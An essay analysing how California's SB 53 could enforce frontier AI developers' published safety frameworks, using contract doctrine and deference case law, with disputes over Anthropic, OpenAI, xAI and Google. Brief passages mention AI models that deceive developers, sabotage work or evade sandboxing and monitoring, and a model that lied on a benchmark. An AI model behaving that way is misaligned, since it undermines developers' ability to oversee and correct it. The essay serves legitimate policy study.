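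One objection to a court going further and rejecting the developer's conclusion is that SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk, and New York's lawmakers deliberately removed a ban on unreasonable risk. A judge who decided for herself what risk was acceptable would be reviving that standard by interpreting a word in the company's own document.

On the other hand, the company chose the word and published it. Suppose a developer's staff estimated that a model had a one-in-ten chance of causing mass deaths, and the company called this risk acceptable and released the model. Hardly any reader of the framework would have understood "acceptable" that way. English judges apply a comparable limit to public bodies, overturning a decision only if it was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Such a limit would let the developer choose the safety level in every ordinary case.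 The attorney general would rarely win on it, but "acceptable" would still rule out some risks.

The attorney general might have a stronger case when a developer relies on a factor that its framework doesn't list. Suppose OpenAI accepted a model's risk mainly because a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous one. When OpenAI describes how it decides whether to accept risk, it mentions the scale and probability of harm, its safeguards, the risk tiers and safety margins, but not competitors. OpenAI could reply that the list is not exhaustive, but it would be defending the release on a ground that no reader could have found there. A developer whose framework listed competitors as a factor would be in a stronger position, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several frameworks that measure risk relative to other companies.

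### How little a framework may contain

A developer can fail to take any step it describes, so a cautious lawyer might recommend describing very few. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that considers SB 53 too weak to serve as a federal standard, argues that nothing in the Act would stop a company from announcing, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

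The legislative history gives this some support. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The committee described the bill as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could answer that it does not.

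The enacted text is less permissive. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a framework must describe *how* the developer approaches each of the ten topics, and some of those topics presuppose that the developer does something. One is internal governance "to ensure implementation of these processes", which presupposes that the developer has processes to implement. The Act also defines a framework as a set of protocols, so a page stating that the company has no protocols would not qualify as a framework.

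ARI probably overstates its point slightly. A company could describe one short test, a very high threshold and a single executive who makes every decision. It would still have protocols, and nothing in the Act would let a court rule them inadequate.

A vague framework raises a different problem from a weak one. A company could answer all ten topics with some version of "we assess risks holistically and apply appropriate mitigations where warranted". This sounds more responsible than ARI's imaginary announcement, but a reader learns less from it. The attorney general could argue that the company has not described how it approaches anything, because a careful developer and a reckless one could both publish the same sentence. If that argument succeeded, the violation would be failing to publish a compliant framework, and the attorney general would not have to prove that the company departed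 from the one it published.

The company would reply, correctly, that the Act sets no level of safety. This doesn't answer the charge, because requiring a company to say what it does is different from requiring it to do more. A better reply is that case-by-case judgment is itself an approach, and perhaps the only honest one for a technology that changes this quickly. Even so, the company could say who makes these judgments and what they consider.

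This suggests that a court could at least require the framework to be clear enough for a person with access to the company's records to tell whether the company followed it. For a judgment call, the framework would have to identify who decides, what evidence they must consider and what record they keep. The FGF's passage on thresholds does fairly well by this measure, but its passage on acceptable risk does worse, mostly because it names no decision-maker. The Act doesn't state this test explicitly, but its requirement that developers comply with their frameworks would mean little if nobody could detect a violation.

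California's statute itself uses discretionary wording that still imposes a definite duty. A developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, which makes the review compulsory but leaves the update to the developer's judgment. A developer that skipped the review could not defend itself by saying that no update was appropriate. Companies could write many of their own commitments in this form, for example by promising to consider outside testing for every model and to record why they did or didn't arrange it.

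Secrecy is a weak reason for vague wording, because California allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A developer worried that a precise threshold for help with biological weapons would be useful to an attacker or a competitor can write the threshold down and withhold it from the public. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

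California has not yet settled how much detail it will expect in frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, lists this question among the choices the state faces as it implements the Act.

### Does the duty to comply produce vaguer frameworks?

A duty to comply gives developers a reason to write vaguely. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer that violates its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". When it is unclear what would trigger the penalty, a lawyer will usually prefer a word like "appropriate" to a specific number.

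The evidence so far doesn't show that developers have responded this way. Vague wording was common before the duty existed. The same study, which appeared in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, found discretionary language at most companies and some commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification.

Some of the loosening came nearly a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, though companies might have made other changes to prepare for the law. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced several specific testing rules, including one on using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, with more general requirements. It also made its requirements for safeguards "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

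The documents written for SB 53 aren't clearly vaguer than the voluntary ones, though one would also expect them to be if liability were the main cause. In the FGF, OpenAI is precise about routine security, such as encrypting model weights in storage and in transit, and loose about release decisions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows much the same pattern, although the duty to comply doesn't apply to it. Anthropic promised filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen for dangerous requests and answers. For more dangerous future models, it recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but didn't say what makes an argument strong.

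Both companies are specific about what they already do and vague about decisions they haven't yet faced. Uncertainty about the technology would explain this at least as well as fear of a penalty. European law also complicates the comparison, because the FGF has to satisfy the EU's code of practice as well. The code has its own criteria for what a framework must contain, and some of the FGF's detail may be there to meet them.

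### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known retreat from a firm commitment came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. In the original 2023 version, which *Silent Revision* quotes, Anthropic had committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment.

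The earlier commitment was less firm than it looked, because it contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic itself would have had to judge whether a competitor was about to pass a threshold and whether the competitor's safeguards were equivalent.

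Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards that it could relax if competitors did less. Under Version 3.0, it starts from lower safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections without conditions, but security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have one, but Anthropic decides what evidence is clear.

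Anthropic changed its policy partly because, it argued, pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Not all critics were persuaded. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company had let readers think the pause was binding and never corrected them. Williams and Freund themselves worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. The Midas Project was less forgiving, and recalled a July 2024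 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

None of these sources attributes the change to SB 53, although the Act had taken effect eight weeks earlier. Anthropic had already assigned its SB 53 obligations to the Frontier Compliance Framework, so removing the pause from a voluntary policy did little to reduce its exposure under the duty to comply. The false-statement rule does cover the voluntary policy and could have made Anthropic's lawyers more cautious, but there is no evidence that it did. Competition, the explanation Anthropic gave, is better supported. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure on voluntary commitments across the industry, where rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety.

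In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency practices could not be "abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Anthropic itself retreated two months later, but it did so publicly and gave reasons.

Anthropic's second reason also matters for enforcement, because a developer that binds itself firmly to stop a release when a model crosses a threshold has a strong motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. The firmer the consequence, the more closely an attorney general should examine who judged whether the model crossed the threshold, what evidence they saw, and whether anyone changed the passing score after the results came in.

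## Illusory promises and good-faith limits on discretion

A developer that writes "we will apply safeguards we judge sufficient" has promised something but kept control over what the promise requires. Contract lawyers have argued about sentences like this for more than a century. Their rules don't apply directly to a safety framework, which isn't a contract. But because SB 53 doesn't define "comply", a judge might well look to contract law to distinguish a promise that leaves some discretion from no promise at all.

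### "I will if I choose to"

Suppose a café owner tells a baker, "I'll buy your bread this year if I feel like it." This sounds like a promise, but it is illusory because the owner remains free to buy nothing. The commentary to section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, explains that words making performance "entirely optional" for the speaker are not a promise.

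This matters because courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in exchange, a requirement called consideration. The café owner gave the baker nothing, so if the baker promised a year's supply of bread in return, that promise isn't binding either.

*Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a section of an older contracts treatise, explains that a promise to do one of several things is still a real promise, and that only an unlimited option makes a promise illusory. A developer that promises either to filter a model's answers or to restrict who can use it has therefore committed itself, even though it can choose the cheaper measure.

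Courts also sometimes find a promise that nobody wrote down. In the classic case, the fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her designs and endorsements in return for half the profits. She then endorsed products without telling Wood and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do any work.

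In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Judge Cardozo rejected this argument for a 4–3 majority of New York's highest court. He accepted that Wood had not promised "in so many words" to make reasonable efforts, but found that the agreement implied that promise. Lady Duff-Gordon's only payment was a share of the profits, so if Wood had done nothing, she would have earned nothing for granting a year of exclusive rights.

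Section 205 of the Restatement goes further and reads into every contract a duty of good faith and fair dealing, called the implied covenant of good faith. Lawyers disagree about what it requires, and Feinman's *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* sets out the two best-known theories. Robert Summers thought that "good faith" had no general meaning and only ruled out various kinds of bad faith. Steven Burton thought that a party acts in bad faith when it tries to take back an opportunity that it gave up by making the contract.

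Burton's theory fits safety frameworks rather well. A company that promises to release a model only with safeguards it judges sufficient gives up the option of launching on schedule whatever it concludes about them. If it judges them insufficient and launches anyway, it takes that option back.

### Honest judgment and reasonable judgment

California's leading case on this kind of discretion concerned a shopping centre. Peter Mattei, a real estate developer, agreed to buy Amelia Hopper's neighbouring land for $57,500. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was subject to a broker obtaining shop leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Before the 120 days were up, Hopper refused to sell. The trial court sided with her and called the agreement illusory, because Mattei apparently could have withdrawn if he disliked the leases.

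The California Supreme Court reversed. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), Justice Spence explained that courts apply one of two tests to a clause that depends on a party's satisfaction. If the clause concerns commercial value, "operative fitness, or mechanical utility", courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns "fancy, taste, or judgment", they ask only whether the party's dissatisfaction is honest.

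Spence applied the honesty test to the leases because whether a lease was satisfactory depended on too many factors, including its length, the rent, and the tenant's finances and type of business. Mattei could therefore reject leases that most buyers would have accepted. But he couldn't pretend to dislike the leases if he had only changed his mind about the land, and that limit was enough to keep his promise from being illusory.

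The honesty and reasonableness tests lead to different results when someone is sincere but unreasonable. A buyer who turned down excellent leases out of a sincere but silly distrust of shoe shops would pass the first test and fail the second.

Either test could apply to AI safeguards. Engineers can measure how often a filter fails to block requests for help with nerve agents, so whether the filter works is close to a question of mechanical utility. Judging whether all the safeguards together are sufficient for a new model is more like judging Mattei's leases, because it depends on who will use the model, what they will try and how much harm they could do. The words "we judge" also point to the company's own opinion, so the honesty test seems to fit the clause as a whole better.

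Unlike Mattei, who might have pretended to be dissatisfied to escape a purchase, a developer might pretend to be satisfied so that it can launch.

Contract law may require more than honesty. *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (Eisenberg, 2018) treats honest belief as the minimum and adds several objective tests. The California Supreme Court has also said that unreasonable conduct can breach the covenant of good faith whatever the motive, though in that case it ruled for the party that had used its discretion to make money.

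### When a contract allows self-interest

In that case, Carma had rented an office floor in San Francisco from Marathon under a ten-year lease at $22 per square foot. If Carma gave notice that it wanted to sublet, Marathon could end the lease, deal directly with the new tenant and keep any profit. In 1983 Carma proposed to sublet most of the floor at $33.32 per square foot. Marathon ended the lease to get the higher rent for itself, and Carma sued.

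In *Carma Developers (Cal.), Inc. v. Marathon Development California, Inc.* (1992), Acting Chief Justice Puglia accepted that a party must use discretionary power in good faith. But Marathon had done what the lease expressly allowed, and its reason was one that anyone reading the lease would have expected. Puglia concluded that such conduct "can never violate" the implied covenant of good faith.

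If discretion must be exercised in good faith, but good faith can't restrict what a contract expressly permits, it is hard to see when the covenant limits an express grant of discretion. Acting Presiding Justice Epstein tried to resolve this problem for the California Court of Appeal in *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995).

A music company had sold Warner Communications the rights to Tom Waits's recordings from 1972 to 1983, in return for royalties and guaranteed minimum payments. Warner could market the recordings or "at our election refrain" from doing so. In 1993 an affiliate of the music company wanted to license four of the songs for an album. Warner had no objection but wouldn't complete the deal without Waits's approval, and Waits refused. The music company claimed that Warner had used its discretion in bad faith.

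Epstein wrote that Warner's promise to market the music or not was, read literally, a "textbook example" of an illusory promise. If it had been Warner's only promise, the court would have implied a duty of good faith to save the contract. But Warner had also guaranteed the minimum payments, which made the contract binding, so the court did not limit Warner's discretion. Epstein concluded that courts can contradict an express grant of discretion only in the "relatively rare" cases where the agreement would otherwise be illusory.

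This decision would help a developer's lawyer, because a safety framework usually contains some firm commitments, such as OpenAI's promise to reassess the FGF every year. The lawyer could argue that these commitments, like Warner's minimum payments, give the framework enough binding content without any limit on the company's judgment about safeguards.

### Pretending to consider

Two years later, the same court decided a case with facts much closer to a safety review. In 1990 the actor and director Sondra Locke settled a lawsuit against Clint Eastwood and signed a development deal with Warner Bros. The studio agreed to pay her $250,000 a year for three years in return for a first look at any project she wanted to develop, and it had 30 days to approve or reject each one. It also agreed either to hire her to direct or to pay her $750,000.

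The studio paid the full $1.5 million but never developed any of Locke's projects. She didn't know that Eastwood had agreed to reimburse the studio if she had no success there. According to one witness, a studio executive said, "we're not going to work with her", and added, "That's Clint's deal."

In *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc.* (1997), the trial court dismissed the case on the ground that judges shouldn't second-guess a studio's creative decisions. On appeal, Presiding Justice Klein agreed that a court could not ask whether the studio's taste was reasonable, but reversed the dismissal of Locke's contract claim. The studio's dissatisfaction had to be genuine, and evidence suggested that it "merely went through the motions" of considering her projects. The appeal court left it to a trial to decide whether the studio had breached the contract.

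The studio had relied on the Waits case, where guaranteed payments had made a duty of good faith unnecessary. Klein answered that Warner Communications had an express right to refrain from marketing the music, while the studio had no such express right to refrain from working with Locke. The studio had discretion over her projects and had to use it honestly, even though it had paid her everything it guaranteed.

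A safety framework that includes the clause "We may, at our election, add safeguards" gives the developer a right to do nothing, as in the Waits case, but the clause "We will apply safeguards we judge sufficient" requires it to make a decision, as in the Locke case. The developer must make that decision honestly, even if it has made firm commitments elsewhere in the framework.

### One clause and three releases

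Suppose a developer includes that clause in its framework and releases a model in one of the following ways.

| What happened | Honesty test | Reasonableness test |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest review.** The safety team spends three weeks testing the safeguards, and the chief executive accepts its finding that they are sufficient. | The developer complied. | The developer complied if a reasonable person would also have found them sufficient. |
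| **No review.** The developer reuses the previous model's safeguards, and nobody considers whether they are sufficient for the new one. | The developer did not comply. | The developer may have complied, if the safeguards happened to be good enough. |
| **Overridden review.** The safety team finds the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive agrees but releases the model to meet the launch date. | The developer did not comply. | The developer probably did not comply, because its own experts' finding is strong evidence against it. |

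If the review was honest, the developer has complied with the clause even if someone later defeats the safeguards. A bad outcome may lead investigators to look harder at the review, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were insincere. Under the reasonableness test, the attorney general could still argue that the safety team overlooked a weakness that any competent team would have found.

The release without a review shows that the reasonableness test isn't always stricter than the honesty test. A lucky developer can pass the reasonableness test without having thought about its safeguards, as long as they were good enough. To pass the honesty test, it must have actually made a judgment. Because the developer in this case wrote "we judge" but never made a judgment, the attorney general hardly needs the implied covenant.

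A very brief review is harder to classify. It could reflect an honest judgment if an experienced engineer spent ten minutes confirming that the new model was almost identical to the last one, but it was only a formality if she signed a form that nobody expected her to read.

If the chief executive overrides the safety team's review, the legal result depends on her reason. The "we" in the clause means the company, and a company can authorise its chief executive to disagree with the safety team. If she read the team's report and sincerely thought it too cautious, the company made an honest judgment, though perhaps a poor one. If she accepted the report and launched anyway, the company released a model with safeguards it had judged insufficient. If she never considered the safeguards because the launch date was fixed, the safety team's judgment was the only one the company made about them.

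Her lawyers might cite Carma's lease, since Marathon also acted for money and won. But anyone who read that lease could see that Marathon might end it for profit. A reader of "safeguards we judge sufficient" would not expect "sufficient" to depend on the launch date, so a developer that wanted to consider commercial timing would have to say so in the clause.

### From contract to statute

To hold a developer to honest judgment under SB 53, the attorney general would need an argument that works without a contract. It might go like this:

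1. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework.
2. The framework includes clauses that leave a decision to the developer's judgment, and the developer must comply with those clauses too.
3. If a developer could comply with such a clause without making an honest judgment, the clause would require nothing.
4. A developer could write all its important safety commitments as clauses of this kind, and the duty to comply would then require almost nothing where it matters most.
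5. A court should avoid reading a statute in a way that makes one of its duties pointless.
6. Complying with such a clause therefore requires the developer to make the judgment honestly.

The six steps establish only a duty of honesty. To show that the developer must also exercise reasonable judgment, the attorney general would need a further premise, such as that readers of a framework are entitled to expect competence as well as sincerity. That may be a sensible thing to want from an AI company, but the six steps don't establish it.

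The obvious objection is that the comparison with contract law is mistaken because a developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 hasn't formed a contract. Under section 17 of the Restatement, which Verkerke reproduces in *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, forming a contract ordinarily requires a bargain, mutual assent and consideration. The developer has no promisee, hasn't bargained with anyone, and has received nothing from the public in exchange.

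This objection doesn't make the frameworks unenforceable. Consideration helps courts decide which promises deserve enforcement, and the California legislature has already decided that frameworks do. Even contract law allows exceptions to the consideration requirement. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court may enforce a promise made without a bargain if someone foreseeably relied on it and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The legislature can create another exception without calling the result a contract.

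But the objection weakens the argument from the implied covenant more. The covenant protects the other party's justified expectations, and here there is no other party. Puglia also wrote that courts imply it to protect a contract's promises, and not "some general public policy interest" outside the contract's purpose, so the attorney general can't simply replace "the other party" with "the public". A narrower argument survives, which depends on what the developer's words mean. A company that writes that it will judge something has said that it will form an opinion, so it hasn't done what it said if it only pretends to have one.

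A second objection is that developers who fail to comply with their frameworks face a civil penalty, whereas a party that breaches the implied covenant usually owes the other side compensation. Courts traditionally read punitive statutes narrowly, so that anyone can find out in advance what the law forbids. A developer could fairly complain if a judge based the penalty on a term that neither it nor the legislature had written. The legislature also wrote a good-faith exception into the false-statement rule but nothing similar into the duty to comply.

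This is a good reason not to add a duty of reasonable judgment. Even in an ordinary contract dispute, the court in *Avidity Partners v. State of California* refused to imply a promise that a timber company could harvest a certain amount each year, partly because the parties had specifically rejected that term in negotiations.

The objection is much weaker against a duty of honest judgment, because that duty comes from the developer's own words. A company that wrote "we judge" in its framework can hardly claim that it didn't expect to have to make a judgment. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally also weakens the objection.

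The attorney general's main reply to both objections is that courts try not to read statutes as futile. The court followed this principle in Carma's case, which involved a California statute that voids a restriction on transferring property if it is "repugnant" to the interest that the owner created. Marathon argued that a restriction couldn't be repugnant to a lease if it only limited the interest that the lease had created. Puglia rejected this reading because no restriction could then be repugnant to a lease that contained it, which would have made the statute "a nullity."

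A developer would be making a similar argument if it claimed that it alone decides what complying with its judgment clauses means. If that were right, it could never fail to comply with them. Marathon still won on other grounds, so reading a statute to avoid futility doesn't guarantee that the party relying on it will win.

The developer's best response is that the duty to comply would be smaller but not futile, because the developer would still have to keep its firm promises, such as conducting an annual review or encrypting model weights. A court trying to avoid futility has to give a statute some effect, but not necessarily the greatest possible effect.

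This response is less convincing because SB 53 is about more than encryption and annual reviews. One of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the developer could fake that review and still comply, its framework would not constrain the decision to release the model, whatever it promised about encryption. Requiring an honest review avoids this without letting a court choose the safeguards.

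A developer could try to escape even that requirement by reserving a right to do nothing, which often works in contracts. Business Law Today's *In Drafting Contracts, the Grant of Discretion Usually Wins the Day* describes a royalties dispute that Disney won because its contracts gave it sole discretion over how to exploit a songwriter's work, although the implied covenant was not before the court.

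If a framework said that the company "may, at its election, release a model with or without further safeguards", it would not require any judgment that the company had to make honestly. The attorney general would have to challenge the framework itself for not describing how the company reviews its safeguards. The company would also have to publish the clause on its website, where its customers could read it.

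## Who interprets an ambiguous framework

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable coding model at the time and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The rating is for models that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI added safeguards against hackers who might misuse the model. The Midas Project said the rating also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived OpenAI or sabotaged its work, and accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by leaving them out.

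Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but replied that the Midas Project had misread it. The legislature hadn't said whose interpretation counts.

### Two readings of one table

The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous capability, one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cyber capability, the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" include protection against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The safeguards column contains no exception for models that need frequent human direction.

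The possible exception is in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. But that explanation begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

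The Midas Project concluded that High cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards, while OpenAI concluded that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the safeguards. It called its own reading the "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions.

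The FGF didn't exist yet in February, so the Preparedness Framework was the best candidate for OpenAI's SB 53 framework. Nolan treated it as the binding document, and OpenAI's reported defence was about what it meant. It didn't fit the Act perfectly, because OpenAI defined severe harm in it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the Act's thresholds. But if OpenAI denied that this was its SB 53 framework, it would have to point to another one it had published by then, or admit that it had none.

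OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the "associated" risk, and the only misalignment risk OpenAI associates with High cyber capability arises with long-range autonomy. A model without that autonomy arguably has no such risk for the safeguards to minimise.

A later table makes it hard to accept that models unable to carry out tasks autonomously are exempt. In it, OpenAI lists claims it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and the first is that the model lacks this ability. If such models were exempt, OpenAI would have no need to list that claim. The list suggests that OpenAI should argue the point in a Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group then assesses, and can't use it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI could answer that the list is general and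 also applies to more dangerous capability levels, for which it hadn't yet specified safeguards.

The Midas Project has the better reading, though a careful reader could hesitate, as Zach Stein-Perlman did ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), his post, lists misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers, but qualifies this with "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

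Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have complied by writing a report with good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as the benchmark TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report.

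Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had failed to comply even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, so he argued that it should have been equally cautious about autonomy. That caution would have been prudent, but it is harder to call it a requirement, because OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy.

### Deference to the developer

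A developer can claim the right to interpret its own framework because it wrote it. OpenAI wrote the table and presumably knows what it meant. Federal courts have accepted a similar claim from government agencies since the 1940s. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police sergeants in St. Louis sued for overtime pay in a case that depended on a Labor Department regulation. The department explained its reading in a brief, and the Supreme Court accepted that reading because it wasn't "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". If a California court treated OpenAI like the Labor Department, OpenAI would probably win.

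The Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Justice Kagan wrote that a judge must first try every ordinary tool of interpretation, and may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable and official, draw on the agency's expertise, and reflect its fair and considered judgment. A reading the agency adopted to defend something it had already done doesn't qualify.

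OpenAI would struggle to meet these conditions. It has expertise in autonomy, and the system card is an official statement. But a judge might find no genuine ambiguity after reading the list of safeguard claims. OpenAI also announced its reading on the day it released the model that the reading excused. It would need records showing that its staff read the table this way before they had a model to release.

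Treating a company like an agency also raises a more basic problem. Kagan justified deference by presuming that Congress usually wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in its own rules. The California legislature let developers write their frameworks, but it is hard to presume that legislators also wanted the defendant in a penalty case to decide what the framework means. Justice Scalia, who wrote *Auer*, came to doubt the rule even for agencies, because an agency that interprets its own regulations gains from writing them vaguely, and a company trying to avoid a penalty has at least as much to gain from vague writing.

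The Midas Project describes two other developers that read their own frameworks generously. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but said its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later added that it had done further safety testing. On the Midas Project's account, xAI added an exception to a plain numerical limit, and that reading should fail even a lenient test, though Google's might pass.

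Employee benefit plans are a closer comparison than regulations, because a private company writes the plan and often decides claims under it. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), Firestone had sold its plastics division and refused severance pay to employees who kept their jobs under the new owner. It wanted the courts to defer to its own reading of the plan. The Supreme Court held that judges should interpret a plan without deferring to the administrator, unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide claims or interpret its terms.

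OpenAI reserved little of that discretion. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision if it is unclear whether a model "is covered". The framework plainly covered GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute was about which safeguards a covered model needs. A court following *Firestone* would therefore not defer to OpenAI's reading.

A developer could easily add a broader clause giving it the final say on every ambiguity. A court might then follow *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008) and weigh the developer's conflict of interest. MetLife decided whether Wanda Glenn qualified for disability benefits and would have to pay them if she did. It encouraged her to tell the Social Security Administration that she couldn't work, and later decided that she could. The Supreme Court treated the conflict as one factor in reviewing MetLife's decision, and said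 a conflict matters less if a company separates the people who decide claims from those who manage its finances. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, and senior management can reject its recommendations, so a court would probably give it limited weight as a safeguard against such a conflict.

California courts have good reasons not to go even that far. The Supreme Court has defended deference partly as a way to encourage employers to offer benefit plans, which they don't have to do, but large frontier developers have to write frameworks whether or not courts defer to them. California insurance law also voids clauses that give an insurer discretion to interpret life and disability policies.

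### Clarifications and amendments

OpenAI presented its note as clarifying what the framework already meant. If that is right, the note can apply to a model released the same day. If the note changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and justify the change.

A court can't simply accept a developer's claim that it is only clarifying its framework, because a company could then remove any commitment by announcing that it had always meant something else. A better test is whether an informed reader of the old text could have reached the new meaning without the company's help. OpenAI's note comes close to passing. If it fails, the note is a poor substitute for a modified framework, because it appears in one model's safety report, and someone who read only the Preparedness Framework wouldn't know that anything had changed.

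The note was also easy to miss. The Midas Project points out that OpenAI began the safety report by announcing that it was activating the safeguards for the High rating, and addressed the missing ones only on page 29.

The note should carry more weight for later models, because readers had by then seen OpenAI's interpretation. The attorney general could still hold OpenAI to the published framework until the company amended it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) discussed the same safeguards again in July, but by then the FGF was in force.

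A clarification that makes a commitment stricter is more believable, because a company has little reason to invent one.

### Reading against the drafter

California contract law has a rule that is nearly the opposite of *Auer*. Under section 1654 of the Civil Code, if the other rules of interpretation leave a contract uncertain, the court reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. Courts often apply this rule to insurance policies. The drafter was in the best position to prevent the uncertainty, and might have left the wording vague so that it could choose a meaning later.

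OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, and the effect of that concession depends on which rule applies. Under *Auer*, the ambiguity would let OpenAI, as the author, choose the meaning, whereas under section 1654 it would decide the dispute for the Midas Project.

A framework isn't a contract, so section 1654 doesn't apply directly, but the reasons for it do. Nobody outside OpenAI negotiated the table, and OpenAI could have rewritten it at any time without permission. But the rule would give developers another incentive to promise less, which is a reason for caution. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, concedes that the state would be punishing the company for having good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. It makes sense to save the rule for cases where both readings are about equally good, which is also how section 1654 works.

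A less punitive standard is to read the framework as an ordinary reader would. Courts generally interpret a contract by what its words would convey to a reasonable person, and they give little weight to a meaning that one side kept to itself. The same approach suits a transparency law like SB 53, because the public can't learn anything from an intention the developer didn't publish.

The reader would need some technical knowledge, because Section 1645 of the Civil Code requires courts to give technical words in a contract their usual meaning in the field. A suitable reader might be an outside safety researcher who knows what a sandbox is but has never seen OpenAI's drafts. Stein-Perlman is close to that reader, and reached a view when no release or penalty depended on it. Stein-Perlman's "probably" is modest support for the Midas Project, but it is better evidence than anything either side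 said after the dispute began.

### The attorney general and the court

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so that office will usually be the first part of government to take a position on what a framework means. It took no position in February. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

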